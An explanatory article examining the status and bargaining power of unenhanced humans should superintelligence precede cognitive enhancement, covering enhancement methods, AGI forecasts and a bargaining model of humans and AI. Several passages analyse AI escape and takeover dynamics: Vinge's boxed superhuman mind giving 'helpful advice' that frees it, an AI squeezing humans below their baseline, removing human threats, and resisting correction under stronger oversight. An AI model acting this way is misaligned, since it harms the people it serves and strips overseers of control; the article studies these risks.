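# The status and bargaining power of unenhanced humans if superintelligence comes before cognitive enhancement

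## Two orders of arrival and what unenhanced people could lose

Superintelligence is an AI, or a population of AIs, far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Cognitive enhancement is technology that greatly raises a person's own cognitive ability. Neither exists yet, and either could come first. If superintelligence does, everyone alive when it arrives will be unenhanced, meaning they will have ordinary human cognitive ability. They could lose bargaining power, which is the ability to get good terms from stronger parties, as well as moral, legal and social status.

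### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "superintelligence" broadly in his 2014 book of that name. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of the book, the term covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. That would include a sped-up copy of a human brain or a biological brain with enough improvements. Reserving the word for AIs distinguishes them from the people who might one day rival them, so that it makes sense to ask which came first.

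*What is Transhumanism?*, an FAQ that the transhumanist movement has maintained since the late 1990s, includes general wisdom and social skills, as well as science, among the fields in question. Social skills matter here because people use them to negotiate. An AI that beat humans only at physics would still negotiate less well than an experienced diplomat.

Part of the gap could come from speed alone. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs on a faster clock "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge told this story to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman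 mind locked up, but the jailers are also a fair first picture of unenhanced humans, who would be formally in charge but unable to judge the advice they get. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind, and Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, however fast, would add up to one human insight.

"Cognitive enhancement" also has a wide meaning. In *Smart Policy* (2009), Bostrom and Roache use it for any extension of the mind's core capacities through better information processing, inside or outside the head. Their examples include education, caffeine, the World Wide Web and peer-reviewed journals. By that definition, nearly everyone is enhanced already. The stronger sense requires a large and general gain in a person's own ability, and the methods Bostrom and Roache describe fall short of it. Memory tricks can improve performance by upwards of 1,000%, but only on specific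 memorisation tasks. Drugs act more broadly, but the typical reported gain is 10 to 20% on some test. A clever tool or an AI adviser does not count either, because its user can lose it overnight, and the further the adviser's ability exceeds the user's, the less the user can check its recommendations.

A posthuman is a being that began as a human, or descends from humans, and whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. The literature often defines the term more broadly. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, requires only one capacity far beyond the present human maximum, which can be healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion. By his definition, a person of ordinary intelligence who stayed healthy for 500 years would be posthuman, though they might be no better at bargaining than anyone else. *What is Transhumanism?* even counts wholly synthetic AIs as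 posthuman. *Transhumanist Values* is closer to the narrow sense used here, and describes a posthuman as "a radically enhanced human". The human origin matters because a being that was once an ordinary person, or whose parents were, might have reasons to care about ordinary people that a machine lacks.

People could stay unenhanced for different reasons. An earlier edition of *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) emphasizes choice, saying that transhumanists want a world in which individuals "may choose to remain unenhanced" and others respect that choice. Some people may lack the money or legal permission for enhancement. If superintelligence comes first, everyone will be unenhanced because nobody will have the technology.

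### The possible sequences

Bostrom's 2014 book describes five routes to a superintelligent mind: building AI, copying a human brain into a computer, improving the biological brain, connecting brains to computers, and improving networks and organisations. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation the same year, he wrote that several paths should eventually get there and that nobody knew which would do so first. For an unenhanced person, there are four sequences to consider.

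Superintelligence may come before enhancement. AIs would then have an advantage over all humans for a period of perhaps months, perhaps generations. Enhancement, quite possibly invented by AIs, would end that period for some people. But by then AIs, or the few people who controlled them, might own the laboratories and set the terms on which others could be enhanced. Humans seeking enhancement would already have lost some of their bargaining power.

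Superintelligence might also come first and enhancement never follow. Enhancement might prove too hard, or a government or the AIs might forbid it. No elite of enhanced humans would then form, so unenhanced people would have no cleverer humans to fear, but also none to appeal to.

If enhancement comes first, unenhanced people deal with more capable humans before they deal with more capable machines. This stage may be short. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the argument in Bostrom's book, shows improved biological cognition as a possible source of weak superintelligence and as something that speeds up work on AI. Bostrom expected machines to overtake people however much biological enhancement improved them.

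The last possibility is that superintelligence and cognitive enhancement arrive together. Vinge imagined interfaces between people and computers so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. Uploading, the copying of a particular person's brain into a computer, would have a similar effect, since an upload on fast hardware would be a posthuman with some of the main advantages of an AI. But a project to upload people might still produce superintelligence first. Bostrom thought a cruder technique that yields a distorted, roughly human mind would likely come before faithful uploading, and that the research would probably lead to AI that borrows from the brain even before that.

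An enhancement may also be invented before a given person can use it. *What is Transhumanism?* concedes that universal access will likely lag behind initial availability. If someone has to wait twenty years for an affordable treatment and superintelligence arrives in the meantime, then superintelligence came before enhancement for that person, even though the treatment already existed.

### Richer, with no say

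How much people lose depends on whether we measure their absolute or relative position, which can move in opposite directions. Absolute position includes health, income and physical safety, and the natural standard for it is how well off humans were before advanced AI (the pre-AI baseline). Relative position is a person's share of wealth and influence compared with everyone else's, including machines'.

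Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40,000 a year before advanced AI. Some years later, AIs do all the bookkeeping, and she lives on a public dividend worth $120,000 at the old prices. Her doctors can cure the illness that killed her mother, and her street is safer. Every other human's income has also tripled, but total output has grown a hundredfold. If humans once received all of that output, they now receive 3% of it. AIs decide what firms build. Elections continue, but parliament no longer controls the budget, so her vote gives her no say over the dividend. Employers don't need her work and the government doesn't need her taxes, so if the dividend were halved next year, she couldn't fight the cut by withholding either.

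*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) calls this kind of outcome "relative disempowerment". In this scenario labour's share of the economy tends towards zero, but people may still benefit from growth because they own capital or because governments redistribute income. Meanwhile AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, and markets may come to serve activities that have little to do with what people want. The economy would be thriving by the usual statistics, but the paper still counts the result as an enormous loss, even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chooses.

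Even someone who cares only about comfort and health has a reason to mind losing influence over the economy. Many people today live contentedly with little such influence, and the bookkeeper could be said to have done very well if her comfort were secure. But her income now depends on the continuing goodwill of whoever pays it, or on rules she can no longer help to enforce. How strong a reason this gives her to mind depends on how reliable that goodwill or those rules are. The scenario describes a possible economy and is not evidence about whether such an economy would treat people kindly for long.

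### Bargaining power and status

Bargaining power is how good an outcome a party can secure through what it can offer, withhold or impose. The bookkeeper lost hers when nobody needed her work anymore. But being needed may not be enough to secure a good outcome. In the formal model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a strong enough bargainer can push humans below their baseline while depending on them completely.

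Status covers several things that a person can lose separately. Moral status is how much a being's interests and claims count morally, whatever its usefulness or rank. Legal status consists of the rights, powers and recognised competence that law gives a person, such as the right to vote or the capacity to sign a contract. Social status is how highly other people regard and rank a person.

In the bookkeeper's case, only bargaining power fell. She may still vote and sue, her neighbours may think as well of her as ever, and injuring her is as wrong as it was before. Legal status can also fall alone. If a legislature took the vote from farm workers whose labour the country cannot do without, they could still strike. Social status can fall alone as well. When a machine masters a craft, the people who practise it may lose the admiration that came with the skill but keep their savings and all their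 rights. *What is Transhumanism?* says stigma may become a problem for either side, with discrimination "against or on behalf of modified people".

Moral status is a harder case because it is not obvious that it can fall at all. Bostrom's 2008 paper distinguishes how well a person's life goes for them from their moral status. An 80-year life full of friendship and achievement is better to have than a short one of poverty and pain, but the two people may matter equally. For the purposes of his argument, Bostrom assumes, but does not try to prove, that human and posthuman persons would have the same moral status.

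Whether the assumption holds depends on the basis of moral status. If that basis is the capacity to suffer, or being a person, the arrival of more intelligent beings doesn't lower the status of unenhanced people. They could lose only other beings' recognition of that status, though this would still be a serious loss. On a theory that grades moral status by mental capacity, unenhanced people could come to rank below posthumans even if the law still treated everyone as equals. *What is Transhumanism?* rejects any strong tie between moral status and species, and allows that posthuman persons could have "at least the same level of moral status" as present humans, which leaves open the possibility that theirs would be higher.

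### Where the question came from

Vinge's 1993 essay is an early source for the comparison. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and wrote that most people who imagined it were thinking of an AI project. He described a second approach, Intelligence Amplification, which starts with human minds and builds on them. He thought this was very likely the easier route, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. His proposals ranged from chess tournaments for human-computer teams to animal experiments in which a developing brain would grow up with access to simulated neural structures.

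Vinge's amplification, like Bostrom and Roache's enhancement, was broad enough to include external tools, and the progress came from those tools while people's brains stayed much as they were. Vinge thought the Internet was advancing fastest of the forms of amplification he listed. In 2009 Bostrom and Roache likewise wrote that non-biomedical means had produced the most dramatic advances so far in what people could effectively do with their minds.

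Safety drew Vinge to amplification. He had hoped to show that it was the less dangerous path because it "allows our participation in a kind of transcendance", but by the end of the essay he no longer claimed so. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have left humans treating competition as deadly, so a being built from scratch might turn out kinder than an improved human. His best case was still one in which humans became their own successors and the memory of their origins tempered whatever injustice followed. For those who stayed unaltered he hoped for "benign treatment", perhaps with the appearance of being masters, though they would hold no real power.

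Ten years later, the 2003 edition of *The Transhumanist FAQ* asked whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would pose a threat to humans who aren't augmented. Its answer relied on laws and institutions that already protect people of unequal ability. The question grouped posthumans and machines together as possible threats, although the two might treat ordinary people very differently. Bostrom's 2014 account of several paths to superintelligence then treated the order of arrival as a separate question, and he preferred that more competent humans come first.

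Participation here means taking part in posthuman development by being enhanced, merging with AI or being uploaded. Owning shares in AI does not count, because it leaves the owner's mind unchanged. Participation might protect the participants if it kept them close enough to the machines in ability to be worth bargaining with. Vinge saw a problem even in the best case. A mind that lives long enough must grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown far enough, with the soul it was originally. If it has little, the person who became posthuman to be safe may not be the one who enjoys that safety, and people who never changed have even less reason to expect its affection. Participation could therefore protect those who take part, those they leave behind, both groups or neither.

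## Why superintelligence may come before cognitive enhancement

Cognitive enhancement could come from selecting embryos, engineering their genes, editing the genes of adults, implanting devices in the brain, taking drugs or emulating a brain in a computer. In late 2026 only embryo selection and drugs are available for enhancement, and both give small gains. The other methods still need years of research, and with any method that starts with an embryo, it takes many more years for the child to grow up. Some current forecasts put general AI well before these methods could produce enhanced adults, and others put it at about the same time.

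### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and compute a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then use the scores to choose which embryo to implant. Selection does not alter any genes, so it can only pick from the children the couple could have had by chance.

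The child's expected gain depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score:

gain in IQ points = i × r × 15 / √2

Here i is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. r is the correlation between the score and ability, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. We divide by √2 because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do.

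Nucleus Genomics, a New York startup, announced a new score in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company claims that the score accounts for about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, so r is about 0.44. The formula then gives about 5 points for the best of five embryos and 7 for the best of ten, matching the company's white paper. Nucleus advertised 14 points, but that is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, and parents who skip the test would on average get a middling one. Each extra embryo also adds less, so choosing the best of a hundred would gain under 12 points, and a typical IVF cycle yields only about five viable embryos.

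Freedom Bunker notes that Nucleus's figure for five embryos is about double the 2.5 points that Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Cell* in 2019. A critic's blog post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the maximum gain from ten embryos at 6 points with scores of this kind. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the limit at 9, using the methods of 2016 and 2017. The claim of 7 is therefore not absurd, but Nucleus reached it after adjusting for the unreliability of the reasoning test it used, and it tested the score only on siblings of European ancestry. The American advertising industry's watchdog found that the company had not shown it could identify the highest-IQ embryo in a group, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Nucleus began scoring embryos only in 2025, so no child chosen with its scores is old enough to show whether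 the claim is right.

Some American clinics already offer polygenic embryo screening. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* describes a patient who paid Nucleus about $10,000. ASRM (2025), the American professional body for reproductive medicine, concluded that the screening is not ready for clinical use. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), ASRM's ethics committee added that doctors should not use it to select nonmedical traits.

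Childhood is the main delay. If a couple selects an embryo in 2027, the child will be born in about 2028 and turn 25 in about 2053. At 25 a gifted person may be starting a research career, but the people who run ministries, armies and large companies are usually much older. If the child reached high office at 50, that would be in about 2078.

Small gains can matter at the top of the range. If the average IQ of a large group rose by 7 points and its spread stayed the same, about four times as many people in it would score above 145. But only couples who go through IVF can use embryo selection of this kind, and nearly all the children would be within the ordinary human range. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years. This kind of selection is available before superintelligence,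 but it is too weak to count as enhancement in the strong sense.

### Engineering a genome

Larger gains would require genomes that ordinary conception almost never produces. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI alignment before turning to human intelligence, wants to create many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the mean. That is 105 points above average on an IQ scale, far beyond what existing tests can measure. About one person in a trillion would reach this level by chance, so probably nobody alive does. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he says he chose this target because he thinks making AI safe involves philosophical problems too hard for today's population to solve in time. He aims no higher because larger changes to human development would carry more risk.

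Germline engineering changes the DNA that a future child starts with. Scientists might edit many variants in a stem cell and then derive an egg, a sperm or an embryo from it. They might also use iterated embryo selection, which means picking the best embryos, turning stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combining these into new embryos and repeating the process. *Iterated embryo selection*, an online reference entry, explains that this would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up, and could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations.

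Benson-Tilsen's worked example uses a polygenic score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ, a correlation with IQ of a little over 1/3. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations would raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. With the accuracy that Nucleus claims, the same calculation gives about 65 points. These gains would be enormous, but still well short of his target of 105 points. To reach it, scientists would need better scores, stronger selection, or parents who were themselves exceptional.

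The calculation also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up in combinations no human has had. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026), which answers the objection that AI is coming too soon for his programme, called this assumption a grave error and warned that side effects take decades to measure. Benson-Tilsen agrees that pushing any trait too far is dangerous and expects safety concerns to limit gains to several standard deviations.

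Nobody can yet engineer a child in this way. A cell needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to develop into a healthy baby, and scientists don't know how to restore them reliably in an engineered cell. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. The technology for editing many genes at once is also immature. Jonathan Anomaly, of the embryo-testing company Herasight, said it "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. If clinics could start in 2035, which would be fast, the first children would turn 25 in about 2061.

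### Changing an adult brain

Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. It would insert variants associated with higher IQ into brain cells. Benson-Tilsen estimates an optimistic ceiling of 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, but this is not a trial result. Many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood, and many cells would not be edited. Current editing tools also damage DNA, and researchers have no good way to deliver them throughout the brain.

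Brain implants might raise ability by adding long-range connections between parts of one brain, or by linking the brains of two people. Benson-Tilsen is less hopeful about linking a brain to a computer, because nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help neurons think. He guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections, while current implants have fewer than 10,000. Each tenfold increase could take several years of research. The electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. He does not estimate how much implants would raise ability.

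Drugs have the shortest delay because people can already take them, but they offer only the modest improvements on particular tests that Bostrom and Roache described. Benson-Tilsen dismisses existing drugs and speculates that signalling molecules could restore a childlike capacity for learning. He says he hasn't studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense.

Brain emulation, the technique behind uploading, could enhance cognition the most. Researchers would scan a brain, simulate its neurons and then improve the software, and skull size wouldn't limit the resulting mind. But processes in neurons that last more than about five seconds are poorly understood, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a useful emulation must include them. He expects emulation to take longer than germline engineering. Like Bostrom, he thinks a partial success could advance AI first.

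Methods for enhancing adults are not obviously faster than germline methods. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying living people, but researchers have to test an adult treatment on volunteers and may wait a year or more to see whether it improves thinking. Benson-Tilsen expects decades of such experiments unless someone funds a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He advocates germline methods, so his comparison isn't neutral, and he concedes that he could easily be wrong. He also warns that the numbers in his summary table of methods are made up.

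### When general AI might arrive

Most forecasts are about general AI, which would match skilled people across a wide range of tasks, rather than superintelligence. Definitions of general AI vary between forecasts. In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900 forecasters. That question requires a single system to pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on tests of academic knowledge and programming. The forecast for "weakly general AI", which has easier requirements, was August 2028.

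In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute set a harder standard, requiring an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

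These experts gave general AI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), and their 50% date would be nearer 2060. They may be too cautious. The institute itself said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Neither forecast gives a date for superintelligence. If general AI came in 2032, an embryo selected in 2027 would reach 25 before superintelligence arrived only if superintelligence took another 21 years. For a child engineered in 2035, the gap would have to be 29 years. If general AI came in 2050, those gaps would shrink to 3 and 11 years. A commenter on the FAQ thinks AI could spend many years improving itself slowly before it finds a way to do so quickly. Benson-Tilsen called this a weird middle ground and expects a system with the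 full advantages of software to improve much faster.

### Whether faster enhancement would still help

Benson-Tilsen concedes much of the objection that AI is coming too soon. In the *FAQ* he writes that germline methods are "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes within 15 years. He uses AGI to mean a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world shortly after its creation, which is closer to superintelligence than to the general AI in the Metaculus question.

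But Benson-Tilsen thinks it makes little sense to be more than 80% confident that AGI will arrive so soon. In his view, today's systems got most of their skills by copying what humans had already worked out. They need far more examples than people do to learn, and they are worse at forming good new concepts. The commenter who expects slow self-improvement disputes part of this, arguing that developers can now train a model by reinforcement, rewarding it when it completes a task, and that the model can pick up skills the people who wrote the task never had. If so, human data is less of a limit than Benson-Tilsen supposes.

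His reply on timing requires only some chance that AGI comes late. Writing as TsviBT (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he had already urged people to prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years as well as within 10. Suppose that strong enhancement would otherwise be ready to avert an AI catastrophe in 50 years, and that faster research brings it forward to 40. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived in the decade between. If that chance is the same every year and we call it h, the benefit is:

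(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

Benson-Tilsen calculates a result of about 5 percentage points when h is 5% a year and about 1 when h is 10%. The same formula can be fitted to the two forecasts above. A yearly chance of 10.9% gives even odds by October 2032, and 2.1% fits both expert figures, the 80% by 2100 and the conditional median of 2050. The table counts from 2026.

| Forecast | Yearly chance of arrival | Chance of no arrival by 2053 | Chance of no arrival by 2061 | Benefit of enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 |
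|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first general AI | 10.9% | 4% | 2% | 0.7 points |
| Benson-Tilsen, short case | 10% | 6% | 3% | 1.0 points |
| Benson-Tilsen, longer case | 5% | 25% | 17% | 5.2 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2.1% | 56% | 48% | 8.2 points |

His reply is correct on the Metaculus forecast but matters little, because ten years of faster progress would raise the chance that strong enhancement precedes general AI only from 0.3% to 1%. On the expert forecast, the same speed-up would raise it from 35% to 43%, which could justify a large research programme. The Metaculus result depends heavily on the assumption that general AI has the same chance of arriving each year. Someone who thinks it will come either within a few years or not for a very long time could accept the Metaculus date and still think enhancement has a much better chance of coming first.

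Benson-Tilsen counts these percentage points as a reduction in existential risk. The reduction is that large only if AGI would otherwise be catastrophic and smarter humans would succeed in making it safe or preventing it. Neither assumption is needed to estimate which technology will arrive first. When he repeated the argument in *New cause area* (2026), a commenter found it only partly compelling, because an enhanced newborn would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. The commenter preferred to build safe AI first and use it to develop enhancement.

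Enhancement research might also affect which comes first even before any enhanced child grew up. Benson-Tilsen suggests that people would have less reason to build AGI if they saw a credible way to get the benefits of superhuman thinking from humans. He doesn't expect the effect to be very large, since many developers want money, power or status and would find another justification for building it.

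### What a pause would change

A pause in AI development would give children more time to grow up before general AI arrives. Suppose a fully effective pause began now and lasted 20 years, after which the yearly chance of general AI returned to its earlier level. On the Metaculus forecast, the chance of having no general AI in 40 years would rise from 1% to 10%. Bringing enhancement forward by a decade would then raise the chance that it comes before general AI by about 7 percentage points instead of 0.7. On the expert forecast, the increase would be about 12 points instead of 8.

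This is why Benson-Tilsen treats a pause and enhancement as parts of one plan. He ranks the pause first, but thinks people would waste it if they made no progress towards a lasting solution during it. He argues that if there is only one such solution, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

Real pauses would probably be less effective than the one in this calculation. Benson-Tilsen himself doubts that a ban could stop every kind of AI research. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, general AI could follow soon after it ended, and much of the added time would be lost. A pause that began in 2027 would also have to last 34 years for a child engineered in 2035 to reach the age of 25. If the rules kept biologists from using AI in their research, they could delay enhancement too.

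## What humans can bargain for with a far more capable AI

Many people hope that humans and AI will need each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for both sides however capable AI becomes. We can test that hope with bargaining theory, which predicts how two parties will divide the gains from cooperating. The division depends on what each party would get if they failed to agree, which can be much less than it had before they met.

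### The disagreement point

Suppose a farmer and a mill owner live on the same stream. Each can earn $40,000 a year alone, and together they can earn $100,000. The disagreement point is what each gets if they make no deal, which here is $40,000 each. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two people in this position would choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Here, they would split the extra $20,000 equally, and each would end up with $50,000.

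Now suppose the mill owner builds a dam and can cut off the farmer's water at no cost to himself. Without a deal, the farmer would get nothing and the mill owner would still get $40,000. Cooperation now adds $60,000 to their combined total. They split that equally, so the mill owner gets $70,000 and the farmer gets $30,000. The farmer accepts because $30,000 is better than nothing, and the mill owner never has to close the dam. But the farmer is $10,000 worse off than if he had no neighbour.

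Nash allowed for such threats in a 1953 paper by making the disagreement point reflect what the parties can do to each other. A later version of the theory gives the parties unequal weights to represent advantages such as patience or speed. If the mill owner's weight were 0.8 and the farmer's 0.2, the mill owner would get $48,000 of the $60,000 and the farmer would get $12,000.

### A model of humans and AI

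Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* applies this theory to two parties, the human population and the AI population. They divide one unit of resources, which we can think of as all the available land, energy and materials. AIs only have to act as if they pursue goals; they don't need to have feelings or negotiate explicitly. Disagreement is whatever would happen if the two sides stopped cooperating. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is the people who control it.

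If humans get a share x of the resources, their payoff is:

human payoff = 1 − e^(−s·x)

Here x is the share of resources humans hold, and s measures how productive those resources are in human hands. Each extra bit of resources adds less to the human payoff than the last. Before AI, humans held everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI raises s, since better medicine and engineering let people live better on less. If s rises to 5, humans need a share of only 1/s = 0.2 to be as well off as before.

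The AI uses the remaining resources for its own goals. It is fully productive only if humans get at least a sustaining share, x̄, which keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. We can set x̄ at 0.1. Six more quantities describe the relationship:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Capability | What the AI achieves for its goals with each unit of resources, at full productivity |
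| θ | Independence | The fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human cooperation |
| δ | Cost of conflict to humans | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | Cost of conflict to the AI | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources |
| p | Bargaining weight | The AI's advantage in patience, commitment and speed, from 0 to 1 |
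| α | Alignment | The weight the AI gives to the human payoff for its own sake, from 0 to 1 |

The AI's overall payoff is (1 − α) times its output plus α times the human payoff. If α = 0, the AI gives humans resources only in exchange for what they supply or to avoid the damage they could do.

### Bargains that leave humans worse off

Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about humans and they can't damage it, so α and γ are both 0. If θ is 0.5, the AI can produce 0.5κ without humans. If it gives them a share x of the resources, large enough to sustain them, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from any such deal that gives them less than half the resources. In general, the AI will give up a share of at most 1 − θ. Humans need a share of 0.2 to reach the baseline, so exchange alone can keep them there only while θ is below 0.8.

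Under this condition, an AI's capability doesn't affect whether the exchange continues. An AI that becomes a hundred times more capable gains a hundred times as much from human cooperation, but it could also achieve a hundred times as much alone. The exchange ends when the AI no longer needs humans. Mohseni compares this to mitochondria, which survive inside other cells partly because those cells need them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the same work.

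While θ is below 0.8, a bargain that restores the baseline is possible, but the two sides may not reach it. Suppose θ and δ are both 0.5, so humans would fall to half their baseline, about 0.316, if bargaining failed. The outcome then depends on the AI's bargaining weight:

| AI's bargaining weight | Human share | Human payoff | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35% | 0.83 | 31% above |
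| 0.5 | 24% | 0.70 | 11% above |
| 0.64 | 20% | 0.63 | level |
| 0.8 | 15% | 0.52 | 17% below |
| close to 1 | 10% | 0.39 | 38% below |

In the last row, humans get only the sustaining share. They accept because 0.39 is better than the 0.316 they would have without a deal. The AI nearly doubles its output, from 0.5κ to 0.9κ. Even at θ = 0, an AI with nearly all the bargaining weight would give up only 10%.

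How much humans would lose in a conflict (δ) matters for the same reason as the mill owner's dam. With equal weights, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the human share from 24% to just under 20%, which puts people slightly below the baseline. If δ were 0, humans could walk away without losing anything and would refuse any deal worth less than 0.632.

An AI's bargaining weight can hurt humans long before the AI becomes independent of them. Mohseni considers a hypothetical path on which the AI's capability rises a thousandfold while its independence (θ), its bargaining weight and the cost of conflict to humans also rise. Human productivity is 3 on this path, so exchange could in principle keep people at the baseline until θ reaches 0.67. But they fall below it when θ is only about 0.34, when the AI would still lose about two-thirds of its productivity without them.

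Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off without any alignment, but the bargain produced such a division in only 37% because of the AI's bargaining weight. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

### What humans could threaten

Humans might still have leverage over a fully independent AI if they could damage it. When γ is above 0, the AI will give up as much as 1 − θ + γ to avoid a breakdown. For a fully independent AI, θ is 1, so this limit equals γ, which the worked example requires to be above 0.2. Humans would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

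A fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output as that output grows. Suppose humans could destroy 0.5 units of output, however large the total. When total output (κ) is 1, the fraction they could destroy (γ) is 0.5, which is more than enough for the threat to secure more than the baseline. When κ reaches 2.5, γ has fallen to 0.2 and the threat no longer does so. At κ = 10, γ is 0.05, and at κ = 100 it is 0.005. Humans could still do the same damage, but beyond κ = 2.5 the AI would rather absorb it than give up a fifth of its resources.

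The result would be different if the damage humans could do grew along with the AI. People who could always shut down half of the world's data centres would keep γ at about 0.5, however much each data centre produced. But Mohseni doesn't count a relationship based only on threats as mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist. An AI in that position would have a reason to remove the threat.

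### How much the AI would have to care

If θ is 1 and γ is 0, an AI that doesn't care about humans loses something with every resource it leaves them. Only alignment can then keep people at the baseline. Giving them the share they need, x = 0.2, costs the AI 0.2κ of its own output and produces a human payoff of 0.632. For this to be worthwhile, α × 0.632 must exceed (1 − α) × 0.2κ. Rearranging gives a lower bound on alignment:

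α > κx / (κx + 0.632)

The bound holds whatever rule the two sides use to divide the gains. If the AI has all the bargaining weight, it picks the share it likes best, and it stops giving once another unit is worth more to its own goals than to its care for humans. In that case the requirement is somewhat higher:

| Capability κ | Lower bound on alignment | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining weight |
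|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A figure such as 0.97 is meaningless without the units for the two payoffs, so engineers cannot use it to determine how aligned a real system must be. The more important result is that, for any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 (perfect alignment) as the AI becomes more capable, as long as its goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if the value the AI gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit as its capability increases, compared with what that unit is worth to humans at the baseline. Calculating as many digits of pi as possible might be such a goal, but calculating exactly a billion digits would not, because the AI would soon have all the computing power it could use.

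Imperfect training would raise the level of alignment required. Developers might teach an AI to care about something measurable that only partly tracks human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are in surveys. Suppose α is 0.97 but half of that weight falls on the part of the measure unrelated to welfare. The AI then bargains like one whose alignment is 0.94, which at κ = 100 would be too low to keep people at the baseline.

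People may also care about being able to correct the AI, as well as about what they consume. The bookkeeper with the tripled income lost this kind of control when her vote stopped affecting the budget. Mohseni gives control a weight c in the human payoff and supposes that humans with full control would correct the AI with probability ρ. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining weight and no gain in consumption could make up for losing all control, humans stay above their baseline only if:

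α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)

Here g is how fully the AI's goal is satisfied, from 0 to 1. If g is 1, c is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, α must be at least 0.71. If oversight improves and ρ rises to 0.9, the minimum rises to 0.82. The AI loses more under better oversight, so it has to care more to accept it. This requirement doesn't grow with capability and applies even to an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy.

### Comparative advantage

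An AI might never become fully independent in the model's sense, even if it could do everything better than people. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people could still have well-paid jobs in such a world because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than others would.

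In Smith's example, an hour of some amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor can produce only $200 in that hour. Having the AI see the patient would gain $1,000 of medicine but lose $2,000 of engineering, whereas hiring the human gains $200 of medicine and keeps the engineering. It therefore makes sense to hire the human, even though the AI is five times as productive as a doctor. Smith argued that making AI more abundant wouldn't remove the human's comparative advantage, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI.

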